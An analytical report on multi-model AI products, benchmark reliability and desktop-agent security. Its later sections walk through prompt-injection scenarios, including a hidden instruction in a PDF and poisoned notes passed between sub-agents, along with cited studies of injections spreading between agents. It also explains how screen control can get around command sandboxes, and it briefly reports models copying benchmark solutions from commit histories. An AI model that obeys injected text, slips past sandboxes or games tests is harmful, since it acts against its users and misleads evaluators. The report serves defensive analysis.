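OpenAI had encouraged developers to adopt SWE-Bench Pro but withdrew that advice after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which describes a separate audit of the whole set, found 15–24% of the cases unsolvable.

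Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject correct solutions. Others check too little and accept incomplete ones. OpenAI also reports that the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with the higher score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of those passes, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

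It's unclear which way this biases the Rubber Duck result. Tasks that every system fails shrink the gain and the gap in proportion, so the gain as a percentage of the gap stays the same. Weak tests probably work against the reviewer, because an incomplete solution already gets full marks and finding the missing part adds nothing to the score. Memory could favour the reviewer, because if GPT-5.4 had seen a project's real fix in training, it would pass that fix on to Sonnet in its advice and raise the score without reviewing any better.

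### How far models share mistakes

A model from another company is useful as a reviewer only if it can catch errors that the model being reviewed can't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, the two models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a larger leaderboard from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

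Coming from the same company raised agreement between two models by only 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face, after adjusting for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as size and architecture. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared company. The regression estimates that if two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both erred if they came from different companies, and about 76% if they came from the same one.

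These results weaken GitHub's argument but don't refute it. The models in a product like Copilot are among the most accurate available, and the most accurate models have the most overlap in their errors. But using two models from one company still differs from having one model check itself. When two closely related Llama models on Helm both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, and a model reviewing its own output may well be closer to that figure than to 76%. Finding a bug in existing code is also a different task from answering a question, so a model might overlook a case when writing a function and still notice the omission when reading one.

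Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, treating each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and this effect was especially strong for models from the same company. They also underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they marked wrong when their own were mistaken. The first result is a reason to choose an outside reviewer. The second suggests that a reviewer weaker than the author will raise more false alarms, which increases f in the formula above.

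### Microsoft's Critique and Council

In the Critique setting of Microsoft's Researcher, Claude reviews a draft written by GPT. Microsoft says this review strengthens the draft's structure and completeness, favours reputable sources and ensures that key statements have citations. Microsoft makes Critique the default once an organisation has enabled Anthropic's models, so many users will get Claude's review without choosing it.

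In Council, GPT and Claude each write a report and a third model judges the results, according to *Microsoft Adds Multi-Model AI to Copilot Researcher* (Hodge, 2026). Microsoft describes a more modest last step, in which the user gets both full reports with a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each adds. The user then picks one or combines them, but may find it hard to tell which of two confidently written reports is right. Critique, by contrast, changes the report itself. If strong models make the same mistakes as often as Kim and colleagues found, agreement between the two reports is only moderately reassuring.

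Microsoft's evidence for Critique is a score on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks that Perplexity built from its own users' requests. According to *DRACO* (2026), experts wrote a checklist for each task, averaging about 39 criteria. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover depth, presentation and citations. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults such as unsupported claims. A judge model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the total weight of the met criteria divided by the total of the positive weights.

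*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), the Microsoft blog post announcing Critique, reports that it leads Perplexity Deep Research by 7.0 points, or 13.88%. Perplexity Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was the best system in the DRACO paper. The 13.8 in some accounts is therefore a relative percentage, not points. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* repeats both numbers.

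If 7.0 points is 13.88% of Perplexity's baseline score, that score was about 50.4. The paper reports three scores for that system, one from each judge model, and only the score GPT-5.2 gave is 50.4.

| System | Judge: GPT-5.2 | Judge: Gemini 3 Pro | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, with Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| Perplexity, with Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
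| Google's Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research, with o3 | 31.7 | 52.1 | 49.4 |

Microsoft therefore almost certainly used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and Researcher scored about 57.4. On the paper's main scale, with Gemini as the judge, a 7-point lead would have been 9.9%. If so, an OpenAI model also graded a report that an OpenAI model had drafted. DRACO's detailed checklists leave less room for favouritism than an open question about quality would, and the top four systems ranked in the same order under all three judges. Still, a run with the Gemini judge would have been easy to compare with the paper's main results.

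Chance probably does not explain the lead. Microsoft gives a standard error of 1.90 points, which puts the 95% interval at roughly 3.3 to 10.7. A bigger problem is that Researcher and Perplexity Deep Research differ in their search tools, prompts and budgets as well as their models. In the table, with the GPT-5.2 judge, Perplexity's harness scored 7.7 points more than Opus 4.6 with ordinary search and code tools. Replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 inside that harness added 7.1 points. Either change is as large as the lead Microsoft attributes to its multi-model design.

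A fairer test of Critique would compare Researcher with the Claude pass, without it, and with a second GPT pass in its place. It would also count tokens. Perplexity's system read about 779,000 tokens per task and took around four minutes, but Microsoft's caption gives neither figure for Researcher.

Perplexity created DRACO, but the benchmark probably favours the company less than one might suspect, because two steps in its design made it harder for Perplexity's system. The tasks came from requests that had left Perplexity's users dissatisfied, and the experts revised any checklist on which the system scored above 90%. However, models still grade the answers, and they may rate a draft polished by another model higher than an expert would.

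### A local model with a cloud adviser

*Perplexity partners with Nvidia to launch Portable Computer* (Nuñez, 2026) reports that Portable Computer's local model has 27 billion parameters and can, with the user's permission, pass a difficult step to a stronger model in the cloud.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Perplexity reports that the local Qwen model completed 59.6% of the tasks alone and 73.0% with Claude Opus 5 as an adviser. Opus 5 alone completed 82.4%. Adding the adviser closed about 59% of the gap between the two models, but the pair still scored 9.4 percentage points below Opus 5 alone. This result supports the claim that a cheap model can get much of the benefit of an expensive one by using it as an adviser, but not the claim that a combination of models beats its best member.

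Sending a random 59% of the tasks to Opus would give the same average score as this arrangement, so it saves money on cloud models only if the advice costs less than 59% of what running Opus on the whole benchmark would. Some users may also want the arrangement for privacy, and those who refuse to send certain steps to the cloud can expect a score between 59.6% and 73.0%.

Perplexity also redesigned the harness to suit small models. According to Nuñez, the company found that models like this one struggle beyond about 100,000 tokens, although they are advertised as handling 260,000. The company shortened the instructions and made the agent load tools only when needed. These changes improve the local model without help from a second company, and some could also be useful in a single-model product.

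### Routers against the best single model

Independent researchers can study mixing more cleanly by collecting many models' answers to the same questions and comparing rules for choosing among them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMRouterBench* with 33 models and 21 datasets. In one part of the study, they used 20 small models of similar size on 15 datasets. The averages below come from that part and are listed in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026).

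| Way of choosing a model | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.79 |
| The best single model for everything | 68.01 |
| The best router | 71.94 |
| The best model for each dataset, in hindsight | 73.10 |
| A correct model for each question, if any exists, in hindsight | 91.64 |

The best router beat the best single model by about 4 points, compared with 5 points if the best model for each dataset had been known in advance. Different models led in mathematics, code and logic, which gives some support to Perplexity's argument that models specialise. The results also suggest that choosing models by subject can add a few points among models of similar size, and that a simple router can achieve most of that gain. The best router in the table sorted questions into clusters and needed no neural-network training.

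With 13 larger models, including GPT-5, the best routers improved on GPT-5 by up to 4% in relative terms, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter, a commercial service, scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from its own larger pool of models. *RouterArena* (2025) runs a live leaderboard that includes commercial routers, which is closer to what customers buy. But, as Li and colleagues note, each system there uses different models, so a system's high rank may reflect the quality of its models more than its routing.

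The last row of the table shows that at least one model in the pool could answer nearly 92% of the questions. Routers fell short of that partly because they chose badly when few models were right, which is when the choice matters most. When no more than three of the 20 models had the right answer, the best router picked one of them only about a quarter of the time. But part of the gap comes from lucky guesses, which no router could predict. If 20 models guessed at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7%.

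One model answering 20 times would benefit from luck in the same way, so the 91.64 figure doesn't show how much using different models adds over repeating one. That depends on how well the second model does on the tasks the first one fails. Suppose again that the best model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and that automatic tests can recognise a correct solution. If a second attempt by the same model solves 10 of the 40 failed tasks, and another company's model solves 14, mixing models gives a total of 74 rather than 70. This can happen even if the other model is weaker overall. If the other model solves only 8, the total is 68, and repeating the best model is better. Average benchmark scores don't show which of these cases applies.

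Repetition and mixing are less useful for research reports, because no automatic test can show which of two reports is right. A judge model or the user has to choose, and either can be wrong.

### Trained orchestrators

A router picks one model per question, but an orchestrator can make several models work together, so it might outperform any single model in its pool. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sells a system trained to do this. *Sakana Fugu* describes two versions, Fugu for everyday work and Fugu Ultra for hard problems with several steps. Each looks like a single model to the customer but calls other companies' models.

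They build on two research systems, Trinity and Conductor. Trinity is a small coordinator that assigns models the roles of thinker, worker and verifier over several turns. Sakana developed it by evolution, varying the coordinator and keeping the versions that did best. Conductor writes instructions for the other models and decides how they communicate. Sakana trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards plans that lead to correct results. According to *Fugu blends models task by task*, Fugu Ultra learned to run five-step workflows in which each agent can see which tools the others have used.

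Sakana reports that Fugu achieves state-of-the-art results among publicly accessible models on SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench and other benchmarks. But *Sakana AI Launches Sakana Fugu* (2026) notes that the rival models' scores come from their own providers. Sakana ran Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro in a harness called mini-swe-agent, while other providers may have used different harnesses and budgets. Those differences alone could shift scores by a few points. OpenAI has also found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

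Conductor's results are more encouraging. VentureBeat's *How Sakana trained a 7B model to orchestrate GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Conductor outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 working alone on difficult reasoning and coding benchmarks. It also beat hand-designed multi-agent systems, with fewer model calls and at a fraction of the cost. This is the best evidence in this report that a combination of models can outperform its strongest model. However, the cost comparison is only with other multi-agent systems. A fair test of performance would give the best model in the pool the same five steps to plan, attempt and check its own work, because a five-step workflow offers several chances to correct an error.

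## What a desktop agent can reach on a personal computer, and what limits it

The harm an agent can do on a laptop depends on what it can reach there, regardless of how the product combines its models. The public evidence on what agents can reach comes from their makers' documentation and one measurement by systems researchers.

### Ambient authority

Someone logged in to a laptop is usually logged in to many other services too. The browser keeps cookies, small pieces of data that sites such as shops and banks use to recognize a user who has already signed in. A programmer's machine may also hold SSH keys, which open remote servers, and API tokens, which let programs use online services in the owner's name. A laptop can also hold a mail archive and tax returns, and a work laptop can connect to the employer's internal systems.

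*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) uses the term ambient authority for cases where an agent inherits all this access, whether or not its task requires it. An attacker who can't read the user's keys may still be able to write a web page that the agent will read. If the agent obeys the page, it uses its own access on the attacker's behalf. Security engineers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

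Huang and colleagues measured how much of this authority ordinary tasks use by recording activity on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks in browsers, office programs, media players and developer tools. They counted files and system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. An unrestricted machine exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls. They used orders of magnitude fewer files than the total, which suggests about a thousand or fewer. This was true whether an agent or a person did the tasks.

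The result supports least privilege, the principle of giving a program only the access its task needs. But the counts don't measure risk directly. Blocking 99% of the files on a machine doesn't remove 99% of the danger if the remaining 1% includes the browser's cookies, which a task on a signed-in website needs. OSWorld's desktops are also test machines, so the counts don't show how sensitive the files on a real laptop are.

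Huang and colleagues propose recording what each application accesses when a person uses it, then limiting the agent to that list. A browser task would then have no access to SSH keys. They acknowledge that agents also use scripts and automation tools that people don't, so a list based on human use is incomplete. Software installation is even harder to restrict this way because it needs irregular access across the system. Commercial products set coarser limits.

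### Operating-system permissions

*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates four kinds of control over an agent: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing, and isolation by the operating system. Only the instructions are advisory. Telling an agent never to open a tax folder makes it less likely to do so, but blocking its access to the folder works even if the model ignores the instruction.

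On a Mac, the user grants each app permissions in the system settings. Apple's *Change Privacy & Security settings on Mac* defines the permissions that matter most for agents.

| macOS grant | What it allows | What a desktop agent could then reach |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Running scripts and system commands that control the Mac | The buttons and text fields of other apps |
| Screen recording | Recording the screen | Anything displayed, including an open email or a message notification |
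| Files and Folders | Access to files in particular locations | Every file in those locations, relevant or not |
| Full Disk Access | Access to all files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari | Years of correspondence, and backups of files deleted long ago |
| Automation | Control of other apps | Whatever the controlled app can do, such as sending mail |

macOS blocks each type of access unless the user grants it to the app, and a grant covers every later task until the user withdraws it. The grants also overlap. A user might refuse Full Disk Access to keep an agent out of her mail, but an agent with Accessibility and screen recording grants can still open Mail and read the messages on the screen. heise online's *OpenAI Codex controls Mac even in locked state* concludes that an app with those two grants can do essentially anything on the computer.

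Covering a private window may not hide it from Codex, which can read the accessibility tree of any open app, according to MacStories. Codex restricts itself to apps the user has approved, but OpenAI's software enforces that rule, not macOS. Codex still can't use its macOS permissions to obtain more, since OpenAI says it can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the system's security and privacy prompts.

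Windows has no close equivalent of the first two grants for ordinary desktop programs, which have traditionally been able to capture the screen and send clicks to other programs without asking. It relies more on user accounts, file access lists, and integrity levels, which rank how much the system trusts a process. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that a low-integrity process can't write to files with a higher level, and that one user can't normally read another's profile folder. These rules protect the system and other people's files, but an agent that runs as the user can reach everything the user can. Wiesen says that Codex runs this way by default, which is why it needs a sandbox. The closest ordinary way to withhold access on Windows is probably to give the agent a separate account without the user's mail or browser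 logins.

### The process sandbox

Codex runs its model's commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, which is built into the system. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the workspace (the current folder and temporary folders) and have no network access. The project's Git history folder in the workspace is read-only, so a sandboxed command can't erase the history a programmer might need to undo its edits. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) also found limits on writing and network access.

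Reading is much less restricted. Wiesen says Codex's default mode can read files almost anywhere, so a command that prints a private key would succeed. The sandbox would stop the command itself from sending the key anywhere, but the harness would append the key to the prompt and send it to the model on OpenAI's servers. Users can prevent this with a permission profile that makes chosen files unreadable, which OpenAI suggests for local secrets. Without one, they rely on the model not to read those files.

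OpenAI's first Windows prototype for Codex tried to block network access by changing settings that most developer tools use, so that their traffic went to a dead address. This didn't enforce the restriction, because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. OpenAI therefore created two extra Windows accounts to run commands and used the firewall to cut one of them off from the internet. Setup now requires administrator rights and has to give the new accounts read access to the real user's profile folder, because otherwise Codex couldn't read many of the files it needs. This access gives up part of the isolation that separate accounts normally provide.

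Wiesen's team had considered Windows Sandbox, a desktop that Windows deletes when the session ends. He calls it a much stronger boundary, but Codex has to work on the user's actual files and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature. His account comes from OpenAI, which makes Codex, but it is more informative than a launch announcement because it describes the weaknesses of the company's own designs in detail.

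Users can also loosen the sandbox more than they intend. If a user turns on network access for commands, those commands can reach any public address unless she also turns on a separate feature that restricts destinations. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a stricter setup for the company's own staff, which allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published configuration also doesn't permit the mode that removes the sandbox.

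### Why sandboxed commands leave clicks free

A sandbox for commands does not restrict clicks on the real desktop. As Wiesen explains, a command's limits pass to every process it starts. An app that the agent operates through the screen is not one of those processes. If Codex opens TextEdit and clicks Save, TextEdit writes the file with its own access, even though a sandboxed command couldn't write to that folder.

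Network restrictions can be bypassed in the same way. If a user blocks network access for commands but lets Codex control her browser, a command could read a private key and the model could then type it into a web form, even with the sandbox working as designed. The model would still have to follow the attacker's instruction, and an approval prompt or scan might stop the attack.

Terminal apps are an especially direct way around the sandbox, because an agent that can type in one can run commands the sandbox doesn't restrict. OpenAI doesn't let Codex's computer use operate terminals or Codex itself, but Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a guide for the command-line version of Claude Code, says the user can approve a terminal after a warning that this is equivalent to shell access. Claude can then click in the terminal but not type. This limit is useful, but clicking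 a button could still run a command that is already set up.

*Codex Computer Use on Windows* (Vaughan, 2026) describes screen control and the command sandbox as complementary, because the user can keep commands sandboxed while the agent controls the screen. This is better than protecting neither, but overall safety still depends on the less protected part.

### App grants and approval prompts

The operating system's permissions are broad, so the makers add narrower ones. Claude and Codex both ask before they use an app. In Claude Code's command-line version, an approval lasts for one session. The software also hides other apps while Claude works, so screenshots reveal less. Claude can view browsers and trading platforms there but not control them. In Cowork, Anthropic blocks some investment and cryptocurrency apps by default, and the user can add others to a blocklist. Codex offers an "Always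 allow" option, which saves the user from repeated prompts but removes the chance to reconsider when a later task is riskier.

Permission to use an app usually gives an agent more access than the task needs. A user who approves Mail so that an agent can find one receipt has also let it see the rest of the mailbox. One app can also trigger actions in another. Anthropic gives the example of a link in an email app that opens in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. The software can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. If opening the link confirms an action on a site where the user is signed in, that may be enough for an attack to succeed.

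An approval prompt covers a particular action instead of a whole app. Codex asks before it edits files outside the workspace or runs commands that need the network. It also always asks before a connector does something destructive, if the connector labels the action as destructive. A badly labelled connector could delete records without triggering that rule. In the usual mode, Codex doesn't need approval to make changes inside the workspace, so it could overwrite the user's draft there without asking.

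A model can also answer the prompt in place of a person. Codex has an optional setting called Auto-review, which sends eligible requests to a reviewer agent. The reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, must refuse critical ones, and needs evidence that the user authorised anything between medium and critical risk. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action doesn't run, which is a sensible default. However, the reviewer sees the recent context along with the planned action, so an injected instruction in that context may reach it too. It also doesn't examine anything that stays inside the sandbox.

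Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in the browser. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says that in "Automatically approve" mode, Claude checks its own actions for signs of data theft or injection. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking the user about each step. This mode is the default in Cowork's side panel, so Claude asks for permission to use new apps but not for every step on a web page. When Claude does ask, the protection depends on whether the user reads the request.

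### Stopping, logging and undoing

The user can stop any of these agents. In Claude Code, pressing Esc anywhere on the Mac aborts the current action. Claude Code intercepts the key press, so an injected instruction can't use Esc to dismiss a dialog box. Gadget Hacks reports that Perplexity has a kill switch. These controls can't undo what an agent has already done, and someone has to notice the problem to use them. Perplexity recommends running its agent around the clock on a Mac mini, where nobody will be watching it much of the time.

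A log can show what happened and why, but it doesn't block anything. Codex can record the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and network blocks. When OpenAI's security tools flag something odd on an employee's machine, another AI agent reads these records and helps the security team decide whether it was an attack, a mistake or expected behaviour. Home users have no such team. Perplexity's reviewable record of each session is more practical for them, though they still have to read it.

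Whether an action can be undone depends on where its effects are. An agent can restore a renamed folder's old name if it recorded it, but it can't take back a message that someone has already read. Version control can restore a source file if the user saved an earlier version. OpenAI warns that changes Codex makes through desktop apps may not appear in Codex's review pane until the app saves them to disk and the project tracks them. Perplexity calls Personal Computer's actions reversible, but heise online's *Perplexity Personal Computer for Mac now testable* left open how that would work in practice.

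### Three products compared

The table compares the three products, mainly using information from their makers' pages. For Perplexity, these include *What is Personal Computer?*, a help centre article by Castellano.

| | Perplexity Personal Computer | Claude computer use | OpenAI Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | The user installs the Mac app and connects folders | Off until the user enables it | Commands run in a sandbox, and screen control requires a plugin |
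| What needs approval | "Sensitive" steps | Each new app, and some actions within apps | Each new app, edits outside the workspace, network use by commands |
| Network access | Through the Comet browser, connectors and Perplexity's servers | Through connectors, the browser and approved apps | Off for commands, available through an approved browser |
| Undo | Perplexity says that actions are reversible | No documented undo for actions in apps | Version control, for files the project tracks |
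| Remote control | The user can start, pause or adjust tasks from an iPhone | Dispatch, which assigns tasks from another device, can start a session | The user can start tasks and answer prompts from a phone |

Codex's rules are the easiest to check, because OpenAI lists the actions that need approval. Perplexity's article refers to "sensitive steps" without defining them, so a user can't tell in advance whether renaming a thousand files would count as one. OpenAI's list makes Codex more predictable on paper, but it doesn't show that Codex is safer in use.

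Perplexity also uses "sandbox" more narrowly than a buyer might assume. Castellano writes that Computer executes actions in an isolated sandbox, but also that it directly operates Mail, Finder and Messages. MacTech's *Personal Computer now available to all users on macOS* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the planning and execution of heavier tasks happen in its cloud sandbox. Most likely, the sandbox covers the cloud work and the files the agent creates there, while actions in Mac apps take place outside it.

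When a user can control the agent remotely from a phone, the computer's security also depends on the phone. AppleInsider's *Personal Computer from Perplexity can make a Mac an always-on AI operator* reports that tasks started on an iPhone require two-factor authentication for sensitive actions, but heise online calls the phone connection probably the most dangerous part of the setup. Both views are reasonable, since two-factor authentication should help if someone learns the user's password but doesn't stop an attacker from misleading an agent that the legitimate user started.

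Codex can work while a Mac is locked, if the user enables this. It briefly unlocks the machine, covers every display and locks it again if it detects keyboard or pointer input. This protects against someone walking past the desk, but not against a malicious web page that Codex opens during the task. On Windows, the machine has to stay unlocked and Codex takes over the cursor, according to KOCPC, a technology site. If that gets in the user's way, KOCPC suggests running Codex inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop. This would also separate Codex from the user's files, as long as the user doesn't share folders with the virtual machine.

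### Agents with their own cloud machines

A virtual machine can also run in a data centre, as SiliconANGLE describes in its account of SPACE, the system Perplexity uses for Computer. SPACE gives each task its own small virtual machine, built with Amazon's Firecracker software. This isolates the task more strongly than a container would, because containers share the core of the operating system with each other. SPACE can save a machine's memory and files as often as every minute and keep them for up to a week, so a long task can resume where it stopped. Perplexity reported more than 1.25 million new sandboxes and 11.9 million reconnections in one week. These figures show heavy use but don't measure how well the isolation works.

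SPACE stores passwords and keys outside the sandbox and supplies access only when a task needs it. An attacker who takes over the sandbox should therefore find no passwords to steal, but may still be able to use the access they provide. For example, an agent that can send mail through a connector can send the wrong mail without seeing the password.

OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet follow the same general plan. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot does unrequested background research, it can use only read-only tools. Dots need approval to make purchases, and users must change passwords themselves.

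Duet runs in a cloud virtual machine with access to over 6,000 apps, according to The Indian Express. It shows the user the planned action before it sends a message or makes a payment. It can't trade stocks or move money between accounts even if the user agrees, whereas in most of these products the user's approval is enough. Like SPACE, Duet keeps passwords and sign-in tokens away from the model.

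### One task in both places

Suppose a photographer asks an agent to collect last year's receipts, add them up and email the total to her accountant. Some receipts are in her mail and the rest are in her Downloads folder. An agent running on her laptop has broad access to files and apps, while one running in the cloud has copies of the receipts and a connection to her mail. One PDF contains a hidden instruction, and the agent obeys it. The table shows what could happen in each case if no approval prompt or other check stops the agent.

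| What the attacker wants | Agent on her laptop | Agent on a cloud machine |
|---|---|---|
| Her tax return, from the Documents folder | Can read it | Can't reach it |
| The Downloads folder deleted | Can delete the originals | Can delete only the copies |
| Other programs on the laptop disrupted | Can close or misuse them | Can't reach them |
| Messages from her bank forwarded | Can forward them | Can forward them |
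| A false total sent to the accountant | Can send it | Can send it |

The first three attacks depend on where the agent runs, but the last two depend on what her mail connection permits. If the connector can only save drafts, as with the roofer's invoice, neither of those two can send mail unless the agent has another way to do so. On a laptop, the agent could open the draft in the Mail app and click Send, so she also has to keep it out of that app.

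Using a cloud agent puts a copy of the receipts on another company's computer, and the agent can't use a Mac program that has no online version. The cloud machine is still usually safer for tasks that involve a few files and some online accounts. If the task needs a desktop program, a second computer or a virtual machine gives some of the same protection, though less if the user signs in to all her usual accounts there. The protection also weakens if she gives a cloud agent access to her laptop, which Dots allows.

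TClone, a system built by Huang and colleagues, is designed to avoid this choice. It copies a running Linux desktop, including open windows and browser sessions, and lets the agent work in the copy. The user's own desktop stays unchanged until the system merges the agent's changes into it or replaces it with the copy. Sharing unchanged memory and files between the copies makes this fast enough to use during a task. In the team's tests, agents finished up to 1.9 times as fast as they did with cloned virtual machines. The tests measured speed and memory use, not resistance to attack, and the prototype requires a modified Linux kernel.

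If the photographer's agent deleted her Downloads folder inside such a copy, she could discard the copy and lose nothing. But TClone can't undo an email sent to the accountant, so Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the copy's network access or holding outgoing actions until someone approves them.

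## Security and privacy when several companies' models share one task

A second company's model adds to the risks of giving an agent access to files and accounts. Models that share a task pass text to each other, so one that reads a malicious web page can mislead another that never saw it. Each model also has its own weaknesses, software has to choose which model to use, and one more company receives part of the user's data.

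Perplexity analysed several of these risks in a submission to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 9 March 2026, about two weeks after it launched Computer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a lightly adapted version as *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. All four authors work at Perplexity, which sells the kind of product they assess. The paper explains what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does. It is still fairly candid, acknowledging that designs like Computer's magnify complexity along with capability.

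### Poisoned notes in a shared folder

Suppose the shopkeeper who wants a web page for her sales figures uses two sub-agents. The research sub-agent reads about charting libraries online but can't change her files, while the coding sub-agent can change files but never goes online. One page the research sub-agent reads contains an injection meant to make her sales file public. The sub-agent mistakes it for advice and includes it in its notes in a shared folder. The coding sub-agent then reads the notes and follows the injected instruction.

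Li and colleagues call it implicit delegation when one agent triggers another's action without a clear chain of authorisation. Here, the shopkeeper never approved the publication, and the research sub-agent never formally requested it. The coding sub-agent becomes a confused deputy for whoever wrote the web page. Through the chain of agents, the attacker has also gained the ability to change files, even though the rule that the web reader may not change them was never broken.

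If the shopkeeper asks for an update next month, a new sub-agent may read the same notes and repeat the mistake, even if the malicious page has disappeared. The cause would be hard to find. Under the roles Computer assigned its models at launch, Google's model would have copied the instruction, one instance of Anthropic's model would have followed it, and another would have assigned the work. Suppliers often hide their models' reasoning, so even Perplexity might not be able to work out why each model acted as it did.

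Most of this could also happen with three copies of Claude. A single agent that could both browse and write files might be no safer, since the injection would go straight into the prompt of an agent with write access. The chain is more dangerous if the second model is more likely to follow instructions in another model's notes than in a web page, which is plausible because the notes may not show where each sentence came from. But dividing the work could also protect the user. A research sub-agent that could return only a library's name and version number could still recommend a bad library, but it would have little room to pass on an instruction.

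### Layers of defence

The submission recommends several layers of defence, on the grounds that an attacker who adapts can get past any single layer. The table applies these layers to the shopkeeper's case.

| Layer | How it works | In the shopkeeper's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Detectors scan incoming text for injections | A detector flags the web page | False alarms |
| Model | Training teaches the model to rank instructions by their source | The coding sub-agent treats the notes as information only | Nothing forces the model to follow the ranking |
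| Execution monitoring | Sandboxes and rules keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions | The plan, fixed before anyone reads the web, doesn't include publishing the file | Someone has to define the legitimate actions in advance |
| Deterministic last line | Ordinary code blocks certain actions, whatever the model writes | The code refuses to copy the sales file anywhere public | It stops only what its rules cover |

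False alarms are a serious problem because harmless pages far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one page in a thousand contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages. Out of 100,000 pages, it would catch 99 of the 100 injections and also flag 999 harmless pages, so 91% of its warnings would be false. A product that discarded every flagged page would lose a lot of useful material.

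The third layer includes a design called CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan. A second model reads the outside text but can't change the plan. This should stop the poisoned notes from making the agent publish something the shopkeeper never requested. The design is harder to apply to open-ended tasks, where the right next step depends on what the agent finds.

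Li and colleagues consider deterministic controls the most mature layer and recommend at least one in every system. They add that shared standards for connecting agents, including the Model Context Protocol, mainly cover authentication and secure transport and don't yet specify what one agent may ask another to do. These recommendations were written for a standards body and don't show which defences Computer itself uses.

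### Experiments on injection between agents

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tests how far injections travel, describing 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, which fell to 4.2% after the researchers added four defences to the system's structure. The 31.2% is the highest rate among the three underlying models tested, which are now fairly old, so it may be too high for a current product. Even at 4.2%, an attacker with 20 independent attempts would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once.

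*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested injections that spread from agent to agent through shared files. The first malicious file took over at least one assistant in 78–100% of runs, depending on the model. In larger simulations of 30 agents, agents infected early each spread the injection to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. An outbreak grows while this number is above 1, and it fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. A few agents and files caused most of the spread, so checking the most widely shared files might prevent much of the harm. Perplexity's Teammates, standing agents that can manage one another, resemble this setting more than Computer's temporary sub-agents do.

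How long an injection lasts depends on where an agent saves it. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), attacks spread at a roughly constant rate when agents saved them in a standing file that the harness loads into an agent's instructions each time the agent starts. Text saved in other files was much less likely to infect the next agent. The attacks tested were the most successful of a larger set, so the results reflect what a skilled attacker could do. They support Perplexity's concern about shared state and suggest that preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions would be a fairly simple precaution.

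*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports less alarming results from a set of smaller trials. Injections mostly failed to extract a secret from agents in a group chat, and in the one case where an agent revealed it, the other two didn't repeat it. Against an orchestrator with sub-agents, one attack failed in all five trials but succeeded in three of five when the attacker could repeat it up to 15 times per trial. If repeated attempts are independent, a success rate of about 6% per attempt would fit both results, so the first five failures are weak evidence that the system was safe.

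### Whether different models protect each other

Using models from several companies can make attacks harder if the attacker has to mislead every model, because a page that misleads one may not mislead another. If misleading any one model is enough, the system is only as safe as the model that is easiest to mislead.

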